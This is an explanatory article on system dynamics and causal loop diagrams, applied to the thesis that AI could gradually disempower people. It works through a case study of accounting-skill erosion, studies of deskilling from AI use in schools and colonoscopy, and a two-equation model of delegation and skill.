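# Causal loop diagrams and system dynamics models of how AI could disempower people

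## Feedback loops, accumulations and the claim of gradual disempowerment

System dynamics is a method for modelling how a system changes over time as its parts affect one another. A modeller identifies the quantities that build up or run down (money in an account, people in a city, skill in a workforce), writes equations for what fills or drains each one, and runs the equations forward on a computer. Modellers often start by sketching a causal loop diagram, which joins words with arrows so that closed chains of cause and effect, called feedback loops, are easy to spot. Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture bit by bit, without a sudden takeover, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them in one role after another. The thesis is largely about feedback, so system dynamics is a natural tool for examining it.

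Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started system dynamics in the mid-1950s. He had worked on feedback control for military equipment and on early digital computers before he joined MIT's new management school in 1956. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle. Forrester worked through the firm's hiring and layoff rules by hand and showed that the firm's structure could produce the cycle without any change in the wider economy. He published *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961, then modelled cities and, at the request of the Club of Rome (an organization concerned with long-run global problems), the world. His former student Dennis Meadows led the follow-up study,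 *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which made the method famous and drew heavy criticism of its computer model, World3.

### Reading a causal loop diagram

Each variable in the diagram is something that can go up or down. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second, and the sign on the arrow shows the direction of the effect. A plus sign means that the second variable moves in the same direction as the first, other things equal, as when a larger bank balance earns more interest. A minus sign means that it moves in the opposite direction, as when a higher price leads to fewer units sold, which it usually does. Two short strokes across an arrow mark a delay.

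Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a loop. A reinforcing loop, labelled R, amplifies a change. For example, interest raises a bank balance, and the higher balance earns more interest. A balancing loop, labelled B, counteracts a change. When a room cools, the thermostat switches the heating on and the room warms up again.

The usual way to tell a reinforcing loop from a balancing one is to count the minus signs. An even number (including zero) makes the loop reinforcing, and an odd number makes it balancing, because each minus sign flips the direction of the change and two flips cancel. The bank loop has no minus signs, and the thermostat loop has one, since a higher temperature means less heating. In The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, John Sterman of MIT calls this the fast way and recommends a slower one, because people easily miscount or put the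 wrong sign on an arrow. The slower way is to imagine a small rise in any variable and follow its effect around the loop. If the variable ends up higher still, the loop is reinforcing.

Sterman also warns about arrows whose sign seems to depend on circumstances, which usually means that one arrow combines two paths. For example, a higher price can raise or lower a firm's revenue because it raises the revenue from each sale but reduces the number of sales. The diagram should show both paths. An arrow must also represent a cause. Ice-cream sales and murders both rise in hot weather, but closing ice-cream shops would not reduce murders, so no arrow should connect the two.

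### Stocks, flows and delays

The arrows in a causal loop diagram do not show which variables accumulate. In *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, Forrester (2009) sorts everything in a system into stocks, which are accumulated quantities, and flows, which are the rates at which stocks fill or drain. A balance sheet lists stocks, for example, and a profit and loss statement lists flows. Stocks need not be physical. Forrester counts a person's reputation as a stock, with good and bad actions as the flow. To identify stocks, Siddiqi's MIT lecture slides, *System Dynamics*, suggest imagining the system frozen at one instant. Anything that can still be measured is a stock. The amount of water in a bathtub could still be measured, but the litres per minute coming out of the tap could not.

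A stock changes by its inflow minus its outflow, so it keeps rising as long as the inflow is larger, even if the inflow is shrinking. For example, a government that halves its deficit is still adding to its debt.

Delays make the lag longer. In an invented example, an engineering office has 200 experienced engineers. Ten leave every year, and ten apprentices who have finished a five-year training replace them. If the office stops hiring apprentices for five years, the number of experienced engineers stays at 200 during the freeze, because the apprentices already in training keep finishing. The office then resumes hiring at the old rate, but nobody finishes training for the next five years, and the number falls to 150. The whole loss comes after the freeze has ended. The number then stays at 150, because ten apprentices finish each year and ten engineers leave.

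People are bad at reasoning about accumulation, even when they have studied a lot of mathematics. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students, all of whom had taken calculus, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each minute of a half-hour. While 96% could find the minute when the most people entered, only 44% could find the minute when the store was fullest, and 31% the minute when it was emptiest. The store is fullest where the two curves cross, at minute 13, because up to then more people come in than go out. About 29% instead chose minute 8, when the net inflow was at its peak. Cronin and colleagues call this mistake the correlation heuristic: people expect a stock to have the same shape as its flow, as when someone judges the skill of a workforce by this year's training budget.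 The mistake persisted in further experiments with simpler displays, more familiar settings and better motivated participants.

Accumulation also affects how to read a plus sign. On an arrow from an inflow to a stock, a plus means that a lower inflow leaves the stock lower than it would otherwise have been, not that the stock goes down. For example, the arrow from births to population carries a plus, but if births fall and still outnumber deaths, the population keeps growing.

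### Two equations and an S-shaped curve

In the simplest reinforcing loop, a stock feeds its own inflow. Write x for the stock, x' for its rate of change and g for the growth rate:

x' = gx

The solution is x(t) = x₀e^(gt), where x₀ is the starting amount. The stock doubles when e^(gt) = 2, at t = ln 2 / g, or about 0.69/g. The doubling time doesn't depend on the starting amount, so going from 1 to 2 takes as long as going from 1 billion to 2 billion. At 7% a year the stock doubles in about ten years, and at 2% in about 35. *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of *The Limits to Growth*, illustrates the danger of exponential growth with a French children's riddle. A water lily doubles in size every day and would cover a pond in 30 days. The owner decides to do nothing until it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29 and leaves one day to act.

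A reinforcing loop can drive decline as well as growth. Albin and Choudhari (1996), in *Generic Structures*, ran this equation with g at 10% from several starting values. When x started above zero it rose at an increasing rate, and when it started below zero it fell at an increasing rate. At exactly zero it stayed constant, but the slightest disturbance would have started it moving in one direction or the other. If x measures the distance from some balance point, the loop amplifies whichever departure happens first, so the same structure can build up a skill or erode it.

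The simplest balancing loop has a goal and an adjustment time, T:

x' = (goal − x)/T

Suppose a team can check 40 cases a week, needs to check 100, and has an adjustment time, T, of six months. The gap is 60, so its weekly capacity at first grows by 10 cases a month. At that pace the team would close the gap in six months, but the pace falls as the gap shrinks, so the gap never fully closes. After six months the team has closed about 63% of it (exactly 1 − 1/e) and can check 78 cases a week. Siddiqi gives 95% after three adjustment times and 98% after four. In this example, the team reaches 95% after 18 months, when it can check 97 cases a week.

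The loop's goal matters as much as its speed. Sterman advises drawing the goal as a separate variable, because people set goals and can revise them under pressure. If managers decide that checking 60 cases a week is enough, the loop works as before but settles at 60.

A delay inside a balancing loop can make a system swing back and forth past its goal. Siddiqi places such delays in measuring the problem, deciding what to do and acting. During the delay, the correction continues after the system has reached its goal, so the system overshoots. The correction then reverses, and the system overshoots the other way. For example, a firm that hires in response to last year's shortage can end up laying people off next year.

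No real quantity grows exponentially for ever. The standard way to add a limit, C, is to multiply the growth by a factor that shrinks as x approaches C:

x' = gx(1 − x/C)

When x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the reinforcing loop has things nearly to itself. As x nears C, the bracket goes to zero and growth stops. Growth is fastest when x is half of C. Here is an invented case, in which a firm delegates 1% of its tasks to AI at the start, g is 0.5 a year and the limit is 100%:

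| Year | Share delegated, with the limit | Same growth, no limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 11% | 12% |
| 10 | 60% | 148% (impossible) |
| 15 | 95% | |

The middle column follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. After five years the two columns are almost the same, so someone with only those five years of data could hardly tell whether there was a limit, let alone where it was. This is a serious problem for any forecast of how far delegation will go.

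### Gradual disempowerment as a claim about feedback

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) asks why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. Part of its answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other part is that these systems have always needed human labour and thinking to work. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

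AI that can do the same work better or more cheaply weakens both influences. Firms and governments that keep using people for this work become less competitive than those that replace them, so even reluctant ones come under pressure to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end with humanity permanently unable to command resources or affect outcomes, which they class as an existential catastrophe. Their argument does not depend on any AI system seeking power or on a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

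In causal loop terms, a balancing loop has been protecting people, and AI weakens one of its arrows. If a state that depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers neglects them, it collects less tax and fields a worse army. This weakness gives its rulers a reason to invest in citizens again, which improves the citizens' condition. The loop is balancing because it has one minus sign (less state strength, more reason to invest). Kulveit and colleagues interpret some of the history of public education and political rights as concessions that states made to get the educated workers and willing soldiers they needed.

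If AI does most of the work and taxes on AI profits fund most of the budget, the state can neglect its citizens and lose very little. Elections may continue and every law may stay in force, but the causal link from the citizens' condition to the strength of the state has weakened, so neglect now leads to little or no correction. Citizens have lost leverage, which is how much an institution would lose if people withheld their work, money, votes or consent.

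Much depends on how far states treat citizens well because they depend on them economically. If they do so mainly because citizens can vote governments out, losing the economic dependence might do limited damage, at least while elections keep their force. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the dependence may matter more than the voting. They point out that labour receives about 60% of US national output and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Those figures show how much the economy runs on people today, but they do not measure how much of people's good treatment comes from being needed, which the argument depends on.

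The thesis also includes reinforcing loops, in which losing some influence makes it easier to lose more. In one loop, firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to invest in learning it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the takeover more likely and more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Because it works through expectations, it can begin before the AI is good enough to do the job.

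An even simpler loop needs no expectations at all, only use. It has four variables:

delegation → (−) practice → (+) skill → (−) reason to delegate further → (+) delegation

The more a translator delegates first drafts to an AI system, the less she practises, so her skill declines, or never develops if she is new to the work. Her own drafts then compare worse with the AI's, which gives her more reason to delegate. In a causal loop diagram, the links from delegation to practice and from skill to delegation have minus signs, and an even number of minus signs makes a loop reinforcing. The loop can also run the other way. A translator who takes some drafts back gets more practice, becomes more skilled and has less reason to delegate.

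Skill is the stock in this loop, and the arrow from practice to skill should carry a delay mark. A translator who stops practising this month will still be good next month. She may notice the time she has saved long before she notices any loss of skill, and by then a week of practice will not reverse it.

Delegation cannot go above 100%, so the loop must flatten out, but the signs alone do not show where or how fast. The arrow from skill to delegation is the least certain of the four. A translator who notices she is getting rusty might delegate more because her own drafts are now worse. She might instead start practising again, which would create a balancing loop from low skill back to practice that counteracts the reinforcing one.

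## How a causal map is drawn from evidence: an accounting firm that lost a skill

The translator's loop came from reasoning alone. To draw such a loop from evidence, a modeller needs people who delegated a task, lost the skill and are willing to talk about it, and firms rarely publicise that kind of failure. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a firm that let researchers in. They call it AccComp and also use pseudonyms for its staff and software.

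AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees and does the accounts of other companies, among other things. Part of this work is fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the falling value of buildings, machines and cars. The rules for a company's accounts differ from those for its taxes, so the accountant has to track the resulting differences. If a company writes off €10,000 of a new machine in its accounts this year and €25,000 in its tax return, the accountant has to carry the €15,000 difference forward. If nobody does this for several years, the differences add up to a mismatch that is very hard to trace.

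In 2008 the firm bought software that did nearly all of this. An accountant entered the purchase price and the depreciation method, and the software calculated the write-offs and produced a report in the layout of the tax form. In 2015 managers wanted one system for the whole company, so they replaced the software with a general accounting package that had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets and found that they no longer knew how to do the work.

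### From interviews to arrows

The researchers came across the lost skill while studying automation in general. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 accountants and managers, and three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling without the old software. The team then interviewed two people at the software's vendor and, later, an expert at the national association of accounting firms. They also interviewed key staff again in 2017 and 2020. In total, they did 25 interviews with 16 people, lasting about 25 hours. In the 2017 round they avoided the term "skill erosion" unless the interviewee used it first, but they did ask whether the software had made people forget anything.

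Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts by attaching short labels to passages and grouping the labels into themes. For example, they grouped remarks about not needing to check the software's output with remarks about copying its figures straight into the tax form. They combined this theme with two similar ones into a variable called automation reliance. Another variable, mindful conduction, covers paying attention to the steps of the task, keeping up with the tax rules and checking the results.

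Coding produced the variables, but drawing the arrows took more guesswork. The whole team sketched possible networks of cause and effect in workshops, then checked them against the transcripts. They settled on an existing pattern called Shifting the Burden, which the management writer Peter Senge popularized. In this pattern a quick fix relieves a problem but weakens the lasting solution, as when a tired person drinks coffee instead of sleeping more. The pattern has two balancing loops and one reinforcing loop, and the researchers added a second reinforcing loop and several outside factors. Starting from a template can bias the result, because someone who expects a harmful side effect will probably find one. The interviews therefore have to support each arrow separately.

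### The four loops

The variable at the centre is the burden of the task: how complex, uncertain and time-consuming it is.

B1, mindfulness: burden → (+) mindful conduction → (+) skill → (−) burden

B2, reliance: burden → (+) automation reliance → (−) burden

R1, individual skill erosion: automation reliance → (+) individual complacency → (−) mindful conduction → (+) skill → (−) burden → (+) automation reliance

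R2, organizational skill erosion: automation reliance → (+) organizational performance → (+) organizational complacency → (−) enforcement of skill maintenance → (+) mindful conduction → (+) skill → (−) burden → (+) automation reliance

B1 and B2 are two ways to make a heavy task lighter. An accountant can get better at it, which takes time, or let the software do it, which works at once. R1 and R2 are the side effects of relying on the software, one through the accountants' attitude and the other through their managers'.

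| Link | Sign | What staff said or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burden → mindful conduction | + | Donna said that matching and verifying figures made her notice her own mistakes. |
| Mindful conduction → skill | + (delayed) | One accountant found checking tax figures by hand "painstaking", but it made the whole process clear. |
| Skill → burden | − | Mary said that as skills improved, she no longer had to keep looking things up in the instructions. |
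| Burden → automation reliance | + | John, the team leader, recalled the excitement of finding a system that would free up time. |
| Automation reliance → burden | − | Betty said that a tax report used to take a single push of a button. |
| Automation reliance → individual complacency | + | Sue said there was no danger, because the software worked. |
| Individual complacency → mindful conduction | − | Amy tuned out during training, and Mary pasted the software's answers into replies to the tax agency. |
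| Automation reliance → organizational performance | + | The accountants spent the time they saved on other work. |
| Organizational performance → organizational complacency | + | John said that all was well while the firm had the software. |
| Organizational complacency → enforcement of skill maintenance | − | Only one accountant had to attend outside training, and nobody assessed the others' skills. |
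| Enforcement of skill maintenance → mindful conduction | + | After the software had gone, managers made training compulsory and staff studied the rules again. |

The evidence in the table supports some links better than others. Donna's remark supports the idea that checking figures by hand catches mistakes, but not that a heavier task makes people more careful. An overloaded accountant might well check less. If so, the first link should have a minus sign, which would give B1 two minus signs instead of one and turn the loop that is supposed to protect skill into a reinforcing loop that can destroy it. The capability trap, in which pressure for output crowds out investment in skill, works this way.

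The end of R1 is also doubtful. According to the map, lost skill makes the task more burdensome, which makes people rely on the software even more. But while the software was running, the accountants relied on it because it worked, and they felt hardly any burden, however little they knew. Up to 2015, then, the interviews mostly support a one-way chain from reliance to lost skill. The best evidence that the loop closes comes from after the switch, when the accountants were struggling and pleaded with managers to automate the task again. This evidence is ambiguous, since highly skilled people might also want to be rid of tedious work. The difference matters for gradual disempowerment because a closed loop can drive further delegation, whereas a one-way chain limits the loss of skill to what the original delegation causes.

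Several arrows enter the map from outside the loops. Changing tax law and clients with large, complicated assets add to the burden. The software's reliability and its ability to handle complex cases increase reliance on it. So do its explanation features, because staff were reassured that they could look up how it had reached a figure. These features could also have supported mindful conduction, but the accountants rarely used them. Strict professional standards can push a firm to enforce training. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledge that the standards did not do this at AccComp, so this arrow is an assumption, which they illustrate with hospitals.

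### Why the loss stayed hidden

The reports were correct whether or not the accountants understood them. The tax agency asked fewer questions than before, and the software supplied the answers. Errors, complaints and delays are the usual signs of a weak team, but here they reflected the combined performance of the accountants and the software, so nobody saw until 2015 how the accountants would do without it.

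The accountants did not know what they had stopped doing, either. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), the first report on the case, describes how staff tried to tell the new system's planners which features it needed. They could not list them all, because they had never noticed some of what the old software did. The planners left out the function that allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, considering it a "luxury feature". After the switch nobody made these allocations, balance sheets stopped matching, and clients asked how they could trust the firm's figures. The one accountant with up-to-date training had already left, unhappy with the decision to drop the software. The firm had to hire the old vendor's consultants to find the error.

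The term "skill erosion" does not quite fit one of the accountants, who had never done fixed-asset work without the software and so had no manual skill to lose. The map's skill variable covers both lost skills and skills never learned, so it does not show that someone who has forgotten a task may need only a refresher, while a newcomer has to learn it from the beginning.

The relearning was slow. Accountants read the law and the old software's manual, and used its old spreadsheets to work out how it had calculated its figures. The firm ran workshops on difficult cases, sent staff to Chamber of Commerce courses and had them write manuals. Training, which had been optional for most staff, became mandatory. By mid-2017 skills were clearly improving. The training probably helped, but the accountants were also doing the work by hand at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement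 came from training and how much from practice.

The firm's accounting manager told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that the return to basics was valuable, but also that automation was the right choice because profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin. Losing the skill might have done little harm if the firm had kept the software and it had kept working. It did harm because the accountants were still legally responsible for reports that they could not check.

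### How far to trust the map

The researchers tested the map on outsiders in two focus groups, in November 2022 and January 2023. Each had two participants from a different accounting company. The researchers sent them a summary in advance, built up the diagram step by step on slides, and asked whether it was easy to understand, addressed a real problem and gave a full account of how skills erode. The participants said skill erosion was a real concern and the model was useful, although they would have found the diagram hard to follow without the explanations. This is weak support for any particular arrow, because the researchers had chosen people with an interest in skill erosion and listed no question about which arrows were wrong.

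The main evidence comes from four employees who had lost or lacked the skill themselves. They were looking back over as much as twelve years, after an upsetting experience, and nobody had tested their skills before, during or after the software's use. The length of that use is also uncertain, since the 2018 report gives more than a decade and the 2023 paper gives seven years. The case is good evidence that experienced professionals can lose a skill without anyone noticing, but it provides little information about how fast this happens. It became known because something went wrong, so it also cannot show how often firms lose skills this way.

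### What today's AI would change

AccComp's software followed rules that its vendor's staff wrote and updated. In Athow's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating…* (2025), Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, calls the software "too perfect". His colleague Joona Ruissalo points out that generative AI's output can look convincing and still be partly wrong, and that a prompt that has worked for a long time can stop working when the vendor changes the model.

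A map for present systems would therefore have to split reliability into two variables: how often the AI is wrong, and how often people notice. Errors that people notice should make them less complacent, which adds a balancing loop that AccComp never had, while unnoticed errors leave complacency unchanged and the firm sends out wrong figures. The arrows from explanation features also need to be rechecked, because the old software could display the rule it had applied, whereas a language model's explanation may not match how it produced the answer.

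Generative AI also differs in the range of tasks it automates. Tapani Rinta-Kahila describes it in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) as the first technology to automate several faculties of thinking and interpretation. A firm that loses one AI tool today can often switch to another, so its staff may never have to relearn the task. They could also use AI to relearn it faster than AccComp's accountants did. We can't tell from the interviews which effect would be stronger.

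The biggest change may be in where a firm can turn for help. AccComp recovered because the vendor's consultants, the Chamber of Commerce's teachers and a few of its own senior staff still had the skill. If a whole profession delegates the same task at the same time, these people gradually lose the skill too, and once society has lost it, firms have nobody to relearn it from.

### Drawing a map step by step

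The same procedure works for other cases, with some precautions that the AccComp study did not take.

1. Describe the problem as a change over time. At AccComp, skill falls unnoticed after 2008, the loss comes to light after 2015, and skill is rising by mid-2017. A rough graph is enough. In the workshops that *Community Group Model Building as a Method for Engaging Participants* describes, participants used their graphs to look for variables missing from the diagram.

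2. Name variables that can rise and fall. "Skill erosion" is a poor name, because it is unclear what a fall in erosion means: skill may be recovering or just declining more slowly. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues put the passages about erosion and those about recovery under one variable, skill level.

3. Draw and sign one arrow at a time. Ask what happens to the second variable if only the first one rises. Then try to argue for the opposite sign, as with burden and mindful conduction.

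4. Write down the evidence for each arrow. *Challenges for gatekeeping*, a study of a health-care pilot in rural China, kept a table of links with the number of every loop that each link belonged to. Few modellers are this careful. Jalali and Beaulieu (2023), in *Strengthening a Weak Link*, reviewed 72 articles with causal loop diagrams and found that only 25% fully identified the sources of the individual links. They recommend marking the authors' own assumptions, for example with a different kind of line. At AccComp, the arrow from professional standards to training would get such a line.

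5. Mark the delays. The AccComp map has one, between mindful conduction and skill. If the informants can say how long the delay was, record that too.

6. Look for loose ends. The first draft in *Challenges for gatekeeping* had several effects that led nowhere, so the researchers went back to the interviews and refined the links. The temptation at this stage is to add an arrow just because it would close a loop.

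7. Check the map with informants, and ask them what is wrong with it. At AccComp the researchers explained their interpretation in the last round of interviews and asked whether they had missed anything. Tomoaia-Cotisel, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorously interpreted quotation analysis for evaluating causal loop diagrams in late-stage conceptualization*, propose a stricter check. The modeller takes a finished draft and a fresh set of transcripts, and notes for each part of the diagram whether people's exact words confirm or contradict it. The informants do not have to learn the notation or even be present.

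Some of this work may soon be automated. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) compares how well language models turn written text into causal loop diagrams, and *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) calls for a standard test of their accuracy. But even a perfect diagram of an interview records only what the speaker believes. The same is true of diagrams that people draw. *Long drives and red tape*, which maps rural US veterans' access to doctors, explains that "causal" describes how the participants understand a link, and does not mean that formal causal inference has established it.

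## The loop between delegation and individual skill

Experiments can test the arrows that interviews suggest. The translator's loop depends on the claims that delegating a task lowers a person's skill at it and that lower skill leads the person to delegate more. Researchers have tested the first claim repeatedly but have hardly tested the second.

### Does delegation lower skill?

Researchers usually let people work with AI, then take it away and test them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. Scientific American reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz about the task, against 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. Because the quiz covered what the engineers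 had just learnt, the trial shows that AI can hinder people from acquiring a skill, but not that it makes them lose one they already have.

In a larger trial, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues had about 1,000 Turkish high-school students practise mathematics and then take a closed-book test in the same 90-minute session. Students who could get answers from GPT-4 did better in practice but scored 17% lower on the test than students without AI. A tutoring version of GPT-4, with guidance from teachers, largely removed this gap, as Heydari (2026) notes in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*. Students can use AI and still do the thinking themselves, so a model of this loop needs to track the work people hand over. Hours of AI use measure this only roughly.

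Some results on whether using AI erodes skill are less clear. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that found neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting gain. It also describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy on new items, tested right after they had used AI, declined from week to week. That study had no comparison group working without AI over the same weeks, so the decline could have another cause, such as boredom.

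*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) follows students for much longer, using up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in one Chinese county. Almost none of them used generative AI in 2022, but about 80% did by June 2025. Because students started at different times, the paper could compare the change in each new user's scores with the change among students who never started. The two groups had almost the same scores and trends before adoption. Six months after adoption, users' homework scores were 18% higher and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Exam scores were 5% lower for students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week and 30% lower for those who reported five hours or more.

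Scores on the high-school and college entrance exams also fell, by 24% and 18%, but the full drop appeared only in students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. One would expect a stock to decline slowly. The exams cover several years of material, and recent adopters had learned most of it without AI.

The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework faster than the fastest non-users. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users were in this group. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores, which suggests that the losses came from practicing less.

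One reason to be careful with these numbers is that the students reported their own starting dates, sometimes years later. Another is that the time saved on homework was only 5–6% of weekly study time, which seems too little to explain a 20% drop in scores. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is especially effective practice and that these students probably outsourced other schoolwork too. A student who loses interest in school might also start using AI and do worse for both reasons. That could account for part of the effect but probably not most, because only five students in the sample had a drop this large without using AI.

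### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before and 22.4% (145 of 648) after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

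The patients in the two periods were not quite alike, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is close to the relative drop in the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that the lack of a statistically significant fall is hard to square with a real loss of skill, but in a study this small it is weak evidence against one. A better reason for doubt is that the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

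*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling. In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after AI was removed. The researchers counted the patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
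| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after AI as before it. But they were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

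The two studies also tested different things. When the researchers measured unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention on their days without AI. This matters for the loop because attention can return the next day, but a person has to rebuild a lost skill through practice.

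Training with AI might even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six endoscopists in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later independent work, though six people are too few to settle the matter.

### Does lower skill lead to more delegation?

The loop closes only if people delegate more because their skill has fallen, and there is little evidence that they do. There is evidence, however, that people delegate more when help costs less. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that participants in a logic-puzzle experiment asked for more help when requests cost less, and that those who asked did worse once the AI was gone.

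The Chinese data offer a rough check on whether weak skill drives delegation, in which case the weakest students should have been the keenest to start using AI. The top third were 3 percentage points more likely to adopt it than the bottom third, and the middle third were 3 points less likely. Among adopters, the best students started two to three months earlier than the weakest. These results don't support the arrow from weak skill to delegation, but they aren't decisive, because starting to use AI is different from using it more and more.

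People may also misjudge their own skill. Students in the Turkish trial did not notice that they had learned less. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which people overestimated their performance with ChatGPT's help. Someone who never works alone cannot compare her own work with the AI's, so a decline in her skill may not affect how much she delegates. She might still delegate more because the AI's answers look good, but that arrow runs from the AI's performance to delegation without passing through her skill.

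### Two stocks and two equations

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, work out what happens if both links hold. Their model has two stocks. Skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Delegation, p, is the share of tasks a person hands to AI, which they treat as a habit that builds up or wears off. The AI's skill, a, is fixed and uses the same scale. In its rescaled form the model is:

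s' = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

p' = κp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning. A person learns only from the tasks she does herself, and she learns less as she gets better because she makes fewer mistakes. The term Δps represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks she delegates and with how much skill she has to lose. The decay parameter Δ sets its strength.

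The second equation compares the person's loss, (1 − s)², with the AI's loss, (1 − a)². Each loss is the square of the gap between actual and perfect work. Delegation rises when the AI's loss is smaller than the person's and falls when it is larger. The adaptation speed, κ, sets how fast delegation changes relative to skill.

The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep both stocks between 0 and 1 and make them change slowly near those limits. Huang and Vishnoi chose them for mathematical reasons and do not claim that human learning has this exact form. The model is also rescaled, so time has no particular unit and zero is the skill level to which a person drifts without practice.

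Suppose first that delegation never changes. Learning and forgetting then balance at a single skill level:

s = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

With 30% of tasks delegated and a decay of 2, this is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Anyone whose skill starts above zero but below perfect ends up at this level.

When delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the person has full skill and delegates nothing. In the other, she has no skill and delegates everything. Between them is a third equilibrium, a saddle point, where her skill equals the AI's and she delegates just enough for learning and forgetting to cancel out:

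s = a, p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa)

A saddle point is like the top of a mountain pass, where a ball can in principle rest but almost any push sends it down one side or the other. The starting points from which a person would end up exactly at the saddle form a curve. Starting points above the curve, where delegation is higher, lead to the low-skill outcome, and those below it lead to the high-skill outcome. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is called its basin of attraction.

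### A worked example

Take an AI skill of 0.5, an adaptation speed of 3 and a decay of 2. The saddle is at skill 0.5 and delegation 0.5/1.5, or one third. Someone who starts with skill 0.4 and delegates 30% of her tasks has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.327. Without AI her loss would be 0.36, so delegating helps at first. Solving the equations in small steps gives the rest:

| Time | Skill with AI | Share delegated | Loss with AI | Skill without AI | Loss without AI |
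| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.327 | 0.40 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 36% | 0.300 | 0.53 | 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.11 | almost 100% | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Long run | 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

Her skill rises at first, because she still does most of the work herself. It peaks at about 0.43 near time 1.7, when she is delegating about 40% of the work, and then falls toward zero. Using AI gives her an advantage only until about time 0.26, well before that peak, after which she would have done better without it.

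She would have trouble noticing this. Her loss with AI is never higher than it was on the first day, and in the long run it is clearly lower. If she compares this year's work with last year's, she may well conclude that delegating was a good idea. The damage shows only in a comparison with the person she would have become without AI, which she has no way to make.

Delegating slightly less at the start would have changed the outcome. At skill 0.4, the boundary between collapse and full skill lies at about 24% delegation. If she had started at 20%, her skill would have passed the AI's, and she would have delegated less and less, ending with full skill. If she had kept delegation fixed at 30%, her skill would have settled at 0.54, so the collapse comes from the feedback between delegation and skill.

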